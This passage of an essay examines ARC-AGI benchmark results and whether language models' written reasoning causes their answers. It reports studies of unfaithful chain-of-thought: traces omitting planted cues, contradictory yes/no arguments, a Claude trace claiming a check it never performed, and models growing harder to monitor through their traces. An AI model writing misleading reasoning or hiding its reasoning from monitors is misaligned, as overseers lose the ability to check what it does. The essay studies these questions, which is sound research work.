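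This weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out, because an ARC puzzle can contain hundreds of cells, and a small loss of accuracy on each symbol could add up.

Shuffling the digits would be a better control. If every 3 became a 7 and every 7 a 1, the model would still see familiar symbols, but a rule that relied on the original order of the colours would usually fail. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model relies on particular numbers. If the score stayed about the same, the trouble with punctuation would probably come from the format, although the model might also have found a new numerical shortcut.

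*A2RBench* (2026), a set of 1,054 generated reasoning puzzles, combines symbol changes with new variants of each starting puzzle. It subtracts a model's accuracy with remapped symbols from its original accuracy and treats the gap as a sign of an "illusion of understanding". Like the drop in GPT-5.2's scores, the gap is ambiguous, because the model may have lost a shortcut or just had more trouble reading the puzzle.

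GPT-5.2's scores on ARC-AGI-1 with symbols were about 82% of its scores with digits, so even if shortcuts caused the whole drop, they would account for less than a fifth of its original score. The remaining rules may still be unintended, since a rule about density or neighbouring cells works equally well with symbols.

### A false theory that won a level

In the games of ARC-AGI-3, each new level tests the theory a player formed on earlier levels. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described an audit of 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. The auditors wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the traces with it, and checked the findings by hand.

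The clearest case is a game called ka59. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported the active character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still won in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

ARC Prize concludes that a model can beat a level without understanding it. The replay supports this and shows how a wrong rule can pass one test and fail the next. On the second level, the false theory gave a wrong prediction and also determined which actions the model tried, and so what it could learn.

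In another game, ar25, Opus 4.7 failed even though it started with a correct theory. It recognised by step 4 that two objects moved as mirror images, and won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror line could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes and still failed.

The auditors also found that models often noticed what an action did but did not work out how it helped them win. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to recreate the target picture. Another common problem was that models mistook new games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

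The audit does not show how often false theories lead to failure. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark's semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Models this weak would usually fail the next level even with a true theory, so a fair test would compare runs that won a level with a true theory against runs that won it with a false one. The agents that searched the traces also had the correct strategy and were looking for reasons for failure, which may have made them quicker to find fault with the reasoning.

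GPT-5.5's explanations call for more caution, because they may not describe how it played in the standard runs that produced its official score. It did not return its reasoning traces in those runs, so ARC Prize prompted it in a separate analysis run to describe how it interpreted the game and what it planned to try.

### Forgetting as another explanation

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* offered a different explanation for such failures. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of truncating them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%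 to 38.3%.

Forgetting could easily explain why a model solves a level and then seems not to have learned the game. It is a weaker explanation for ka59, where Opus 4.7 carried a false theory forward. But forgetting and a false theory could both contribute to a failure if a short note preserved the theory while the model lost the observations that might have corrected it.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested a way to catch false theories earlier. A coding agent wrote its theory of a game as a program, replayed its past actions in that program, and compared the predicted screens with those it had seen. A mismatch showed that the theory needed revision, but a perfect match showed only that the theory fitted the moves so far, much as an unintended rule fits the demonstrations.

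Agents told to make these checks scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though sometimes narrowly. They also received ready-made templates and checking programs, so the advantage may not come from the checks alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they completed every level of the 25 public games at the two highest effort settings. At the highest setting, an agent that kept its theory only as text also completed every level, so a strong enough model did not need the formal checks. Rodionov cautions that this model was released after the public games and that the result may not hold for hidden games.

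### Audits of later models

ARC Prize said in May that it would keep auditing every major frontier release. It has published observations about several later models, but apparently no comparable audit of those that score far higher.

The closest follow-up is ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It reports that Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, won more early levels than Opus 4.7 but misattributed its wins, so the problem seen in ka59 persisted. On ar25, Opus 4.8 stated the reflection rule by the fifth frame and won the first level in 24 actions.

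According to the same notes, Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions for that level and never stated the rule, whereas according to the May audit, it read the mirrored movement correctly by step 4. The two accounts may describe different runs, but either way, a single trace is weak evidence of what a model understands.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize similarly found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them.

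These observations describe how the models succeeded, but not how often a model won a level with a false theory or what happened next. False theories must at least have wasted fewer actions than before, because GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and testing a wrong idea uses actions. Outsiders would struggle to check its best runs for lucky wins, because only OpenAI can read the reasoning those runs relied on.

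## Whether written reasoning causes the answer, and how far to trust it on benchmarks

A model can state a rule that describes its grid perfectly but that it didn't use to produce the grid. Comparing the rule with the grid can't reveal this, so researchers have to change something, such as the question, the trace or the training data, and see whether the answer changes too. Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, maths and mazes, so not all the results apply to ARC.

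Even if writing before answering improves a model's answers, the content of the writing may not determine them. Similarly, pacing around a room may help someone think even though the route has nothing to do with the idea.

### Planted cues

To test whether a trace leaves something out, researchers can plant an influence and look for it in the trace. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A cue might be a remark that favours one option. When a cue influenced a model's answer, they checked whether the trace described that influence.

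DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. The other two reasoning models tested, based on Qwen-2.5 and Gemini 2, also described cues much more reliably than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o.

R1 still left out a known influence about two times in five, so its traces were incomplete. The reasoning they did contain may also have affected the answer.

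*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. It instead searches for changes to a prompt that alter what a model does, then checks them against the model's explanation. This method found many more unfaithful traces. It also found traces that contained nothing false but omitted an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from them. For Qwen3-8B, tools for inspecting the network's internals added nothing to what researchers could predict from the transcript alone.

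On ARC, the colour numbering could serve as a natural cue. If a model's stated rule mentions only shapes and positions, but renumbering the colours changes where the model places objects, the numbers probably influenced the answer.

### Contradictory answers and illogical shortcuts

Traces might be more faithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions. Each pair contains a question and its reverse, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, so a model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

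When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked the reverse, where the same reasoning leads to yes, it still answered no in 126 of 200. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues give, it argued instead that the comparison means little for places on different continents, and each argument seems plausible to a reader who hasn't seen the other.

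They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and a general leaning towards yes or no could explain which version it got wrong. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was much lower for most reasoning models: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens. (A larger budget made Claude's rate slightly higher, partly because it made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.)

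In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, perhaps because the change in wording led the model to recall different ones. In other unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% per model, the model kept its facts but switched its argument, which recalling different facts cannot explain.

The low rates are encouraging for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ConceptARC rules the Santa Fe team labelled, but we can infer little from them about its grids. The test detects only strong leanings towards yes or no, whereas ARC answers are grids. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

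Their second experiment is closer to the ARC problem because it examines correct answers. Six models attempted 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university maths competition. The researchers kept the correct answers and looked for steps that were clearly illogical, mattered to the stated argument, and were not acknowledged in the trace. A model screened the steps using eight questions, and people reviewed the steps it flagged.

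In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was correct, but the trace contained no such examination. When the researchers showed Claude the same step in a new conversation, it identified the deduction as invalid.

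Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than non-reasoning models from the same developers. The shortcuts reappeared in 65% of new attempts at the problems where reviewers had confirmed them, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so they were not random slips.

A model can guess that *n* = 1 is the only solution to a maths problem, but it is unlikely to guess a grid with hundreds of cells. A trace that skips the hard step is therefore stronger evidence on ARC than in maths that the network did some work it did not write down. A similar risk on ARC is that the model writes that a rule fits every demonstration after checking only one in its trace.

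### Training on irrelevant traces

In the most striking causal experiment, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Semantics*) trained small models to find paths through 30 by 30 mazes, the size of the largest ARC grids. The group includes Subbarao Kambhampati, who holds that models answer by approximate retrieval.

They used mazes because a computer can check every step of the reasoning. The traces came from A\*, a standard search method that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

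*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

where *g(n)* is the number of steps from the start to cell *n*, and *h(n)* is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of a trace records a cell that the search has added to its list or finished exploring. A checking program replays the trace and rejects it at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

The researchers trained one set of models on mazes with their correct traces and paths. For a second set, they shuffled the traces, so each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from an unrelated maze. They trained a third set on the paths alone. Each model had about 380 million parameters, started from random values and was trained on 500,000 mazes. The researchers then trained the models with traces further, using reinforcement learning.

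| Type of maze | Traces in training | Solved | Valid traces among solved | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among solved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

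*Each model was tested on new mazes of the type it had trained on.*

Models that produced traces about the wrong maze solved at least as many mazes as models that produced correct traces, and far more than the model that produced no trace. Producing a trace clearly helped, but a trace about the wrong maze cannot have supplied the path, so the network must have computed the path from the maze itself while generating the trace.

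This proves that a network can solve a spatial problem on a large grid while producing an irrelevant trace, but not that the models with correct traces ignored them. On mazes without loops, nearly all of those models' correct paths came with a valid trace, as one would expect if they were following it. The researchers could have tested this by altering those models' traces at test time and checking whether the paths changed.

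The checking program is also strict, so a long trace with one illegal step counts as invalid even if the model used the rest. Still, the link between trace and answer weakened as the mazes got harder. In a separate run with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace at the difficulty the model had trained on, but only 51.8% did on the hardest mazes.

The effect of reinforcement learning is most relevant to models trained on benchmarks like ARC. Such training typically rewards correct answers regardless of the trace. On the cave-like mazes, it raised the share solved from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, validity stayed high. A model's score can therefore rise while its explanations get worse. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he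 doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces.

These models had never learned ordinary language, whereas a commercial model has seen huge amounts of text in which reasoning does lead to conclusions. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, but they also chose the traces it trained on. No leading developer is known to train its models on deliberately mismatched traces, so the experiment is better evidence of what is possible than of what o3 or GPT-6 does.

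### Dots, deleted steps and disturbed questions

Irrelevant text may help because every extra token lets the network do more computation before it has to answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine.

More recently, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a similar effect in a frontier model. Researchers told GPT-6 Astra to answer immediately but added a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on) after the question. A count to 500 raised its accuracy on competition maths by 12.4 points from a baseline of 77.1%. The filler made no clear difference on several other tasks, and a count to ten lowered accuracy by 14.2 points on one test of strategic reasoning with numbers. The researchers did not try filler on ARC puzzles.

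In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps that open-weight reasoning models wrote had "minimal causal impact" on the models' answers to maths questions. According to Quanta Magazine, removing half of the steps barely lowered performance.

However, a step can have little effect for a harmless reason. Suppose a model working on an ARC puzzle infers a rule from two demonstrations and then checks it on the third. If the rule was right, deleting the check from the trace will not change the answer grid, even though the model may really have checked the rule. When two steps establish the same fact, deleting either one can also have little effect, because the model can rely on the other. And if 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect, the other 40% to 70% had more, so these models' answers did depend on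 parts of their traces.

The last kind of experiment disturbs the question. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, looked for small changes that spoil a model's reasoning but leave its correct answer alone. Their method, MATCHA, has the model answer first and explain afterwards:

1. Insert random tokens into the question.
2. Calculate which replacements for those tokens would disrupt the explanation most while disturbing the answer least.
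3. Have a second model reject any replacement that changes the question's meaning.
4. Count a success if the answer is still correct but another judge finds the explanation wrong.

The second step maximises

*L_c − λL_a*

where *L_c* measures how far the explanation has moved from the original, *L_a* measures the same for the answer, and *λ* adjusts for their lengths.

Researchers asked a small DeepSeek-R1 model how many balloons three people have in total if they have 9, 5 and 2. It answered 16 and explained this correctly. After the researchers inserted nonsense, the model still answered 16, but in its explanation it counted part of the nonsense as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached 18, then identified the contradiction.

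Jiang and colleagues found that explanations were more fragile for multi-step and commonsense questions than for logical ones. The model gave each explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have caused the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model's answer can be stable when its justification is not, but it cannot show that a model ignores reasoning it writes before answering.

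That makes MATCHA more relevant to stated rules than to traces, because a reasoning model may state its rule after finding the grid.

### When a model has to write to succeed

Researchers who rely on traces can accept most of these results. They care about monitorability, which is whether reading a trace helps them predict or detect what a model does, and an incomplete trace can still help. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at their actions and outputs.

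The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest when the model needs the text to reach its answer. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so their scratch paper has to contain the intermediate results, even if it leaves out why they chose that method. Similarly, if a model cannot solve a problem without writing, it has to do at least some of the necessary work in the trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore accepts traces that are not completely faithful, as long as an observer can tell what the model used the text to think about, which rules out reasoning in a private code.

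The maze experiment shows why this argument should be applied with care. The models with swapped traces needed to write in some sense, since the model without traces did so badly, yet what they wrote was useless to a reader. If accuracy drops when a model can't write, it needs to produce tokens, but only further tests can show whether it needs those particular words.

Models also need to write less than they used to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. They found that models that had learned to predict text better also reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training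 on text generated by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

They call these imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, likewise reported that models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

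The evidence is less settled on how well models can control their reasoning traces. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly poor at this and quickly got worse with more post-training. The November study found that reinforcement learning can improve this ability. The effect may depend on the kind of training, which would fit the warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable traces could be a by-product of how developers currently train models.

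Training might also improve traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will answer. This made traces more consistent with outputs in all their settings and more relevant to the final answer. On ARC, researchers would have to remove the finished grid from the trace before applying this measure, because a trace that contains the grid is as informative as possible about the output even if it explains nothing.

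### Tests on ARC puzzles

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Faithfulness percentages from MMLU or mazes therefore cannot replace measurements on ARC, of which there are few.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, come closest to testing whether written reasoning causes the answer. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning turned off on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 15.5% when it had to answer directly and 30.0% when the prompt asked for structured reasoning first. If it solved most of the first group again when prompted to reason, then about half of its successes with reasoning depended on writing the reasoning out.

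They also built a larger system in which some copies of the model describe patterns in words and others turn the descriptions into Python programs. It solved 57.5% of the puzzles when it could submit two answers. The score fell by 5.75 points without the scratchpad where the program-writing copies can make notes, but by only 0.75 points without feedback to those copies on how their programs did on the demonstrations.

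Writing out reasoning causes some correct answers on ARC. Moghe and Chin wanted to measure the benefit of writing rather than whether the model follows what it writes, so they did not include a control that replaced the reasoning with dots or with reasoning about another puzzle. Either replacement might have produced part of the gain.

Written reasoning does not always help. In MIRAGE, Li and colleagues' study of number-list puzzles, GPT-4o did worse when it had to write a rule and then apply it. This also suggests that the written rule affects the answer, since otherwise GPT-4o should have done as well as before.

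*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model got 92% of 413 ARC-AGI-1 items and 55% of 161 ARC-AGI-2 items right when told to give its answer as the very first token. These are not standard scores, because each item has a one-token answer instead of a full grid, and some may need only part of the puzzle's rule. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Still, the results suggest that it often works out enough of the rule to answer without writing any reasoning. When such a model does write out its reasoning for an easy puzzle, the text may describe something it could already do. Written reasoning is better evidence of how the model found its answer when the model fails the same puzzle without it.

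Nobody appears to have altered the rule in a model's trace on an ARC puzzle and checked whether the grid follows. Grids are well suited to this, because different rules predict different outputs cell by cell. With an open-weight model, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Let the model write its trace, and stop it before it gives the grid.
2. Replace its rule throughout the trace with another rule that also fits every demonstration but gives a different output on the test input.
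3. Let the model continue, and see which rule its grid matches.
4. Repeat with dots, and with a trace from another puzzle, in place of the reasoning.

The replacement rule has to fit the demonstrations because they are still in the model's input. If the rule is obviously false, a model that gives its original answer may have either ignored the rule or read it and corrected the error.

The made-up puzzle about rows of three cells shows how this would work. Two rules fit its two demonstrations: "take the middle cell" and "of the rarest values, take the second smallest, or the only one". On the row 6 2 8, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 6. If the model wrote the first rule, a researcher could replace it with the second and see whether the answer changes. If the model then answered 6, the text controlled the answer. If it still answered 2, the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps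 from solving the puzzle again.

### Raw traces that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the models that score highest on ARC, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw traces private and share at most a summary.

A summary is a poor substitute for the raw trace. Researchers cannot delete or replace steps in a text they do not have. If a summary does not mention a planted cue, the raw trace may still have mentioned it. Summaries also tend to leave out repetition and abandoned ideas, so a reader may see a direct argument where the model tried five rules and happened to keep the last. A judgment of the reasoning's quality would then partly reflect the summariser's work.

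In its analysis run for GPT-5.5, ARC Prize asked the model to explain itself separately from the scored attempt. An explanation obtained this way is new text, and its relation to the scored attempt is unknown.

The causal evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models and small models that researchers trained themselves. Only the companies can establish whether the findings hold for their latest products. They have started publishing some of the relevant work, such as the study by Wang, Low and colleagues, but they choose what to measure and release.

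Companies could disclose more without publishing the traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on monitoring a trace, and proposes an indicator for each. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators look bad, the earliest one shows where the problem began. Outsiders would still have to trust the companies' measurements, but they could at least compare models.

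Outsiders can test a model's hidden reasoning through its behaviour. They can renumber the colours, rotate the grids or add test inputs, and see whether the model does what its stated rule predicts. This works with any model, but it can only show that the stated rule is a wrong or incomplete account of the model's answers.

### What a reader can conclude from a benchmark result

A correct grid shows that the model can produce the right output for that input. Unless the puzzle has only a few plausible outputs, it also shows that some computation in the network picked up a real regularity in the demonstrations. It does not show which regularity, so finding out whether the model will handle other inputs requires testing it on them.

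A plausible rule next to a correct grid is useful, whether or not the rule caused the answer. In the ConceptARC data, o3 produced the correct grid far more often when it stated the intended rule than when it stated an incorrect one. A reader can use the stated rule as a hypothesis about how the model will answer new inputs, and should drop it if those answers don't fit. The rule alone gives no reason to believe that the model applied it to get the answer.

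A readable trace is the hardest kind to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones, because a trace may omit whatever decided the answer. This is sensible advice for ordinary models, but it can fail. On the mazes, discounting every answer with an invalid trace would have meant rejecting all the correct paths from the best-performing models. How much a flawed trace should count against an answer depends on the model, and researchers can measure this by comparing the accuracy of answers with sound traces to that of answers with flawed ones.

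An error about a demonstration should count against an ARC trace more than an abandoned idea does. If the final rule in the trace fails on one of the demonstrations, either the model's rule is wrong or the written rule isn't the one it used. Either is a reason not to rely on the explanation, even when the output grid is correct.

### What to report beside accuracy

Benchmark organisers could give readers much more to go on, mostly with methods that already exist:

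- **Several test inputs per puzzle.** The share of puzzles with every input correct says more about the rule than average accuracy does. It should come with results from repeated runs, because models also slip at random.
- **Both kinds of mismatch.** Organisers should count correct grids without an intended rule separately from wrong grids with one. They should also state how they treated unclear rules and how often their raters agreed.
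- **A score without written reasoning.** This shows how much the model depends on writing. A second score with meaningless filler of similar length would help to separate the effect of the content from that of extra computation.
- **The form of the trace.** Readers should know whether the text is raw, summarised or written afterwards, and whether the model could run code. If a program produced the grid, organisers should publish the program, since anyone can rerun it.
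- **Legibility and coverage.** *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes to score whether a person can follow a trace and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the final output. Neither measures faithfulness. On ARC, organisers could test coverage directly by removing the final grid from the trace and asking someone who has not seen the demonstrations to apply the reasoning to the test input.
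- **An editing test, where possible.** For open-weight models, organisers could report how often the grid changes to match a replaced rule. Companies could run the same test on their closed models and publish the percentage without revealing a single trace.
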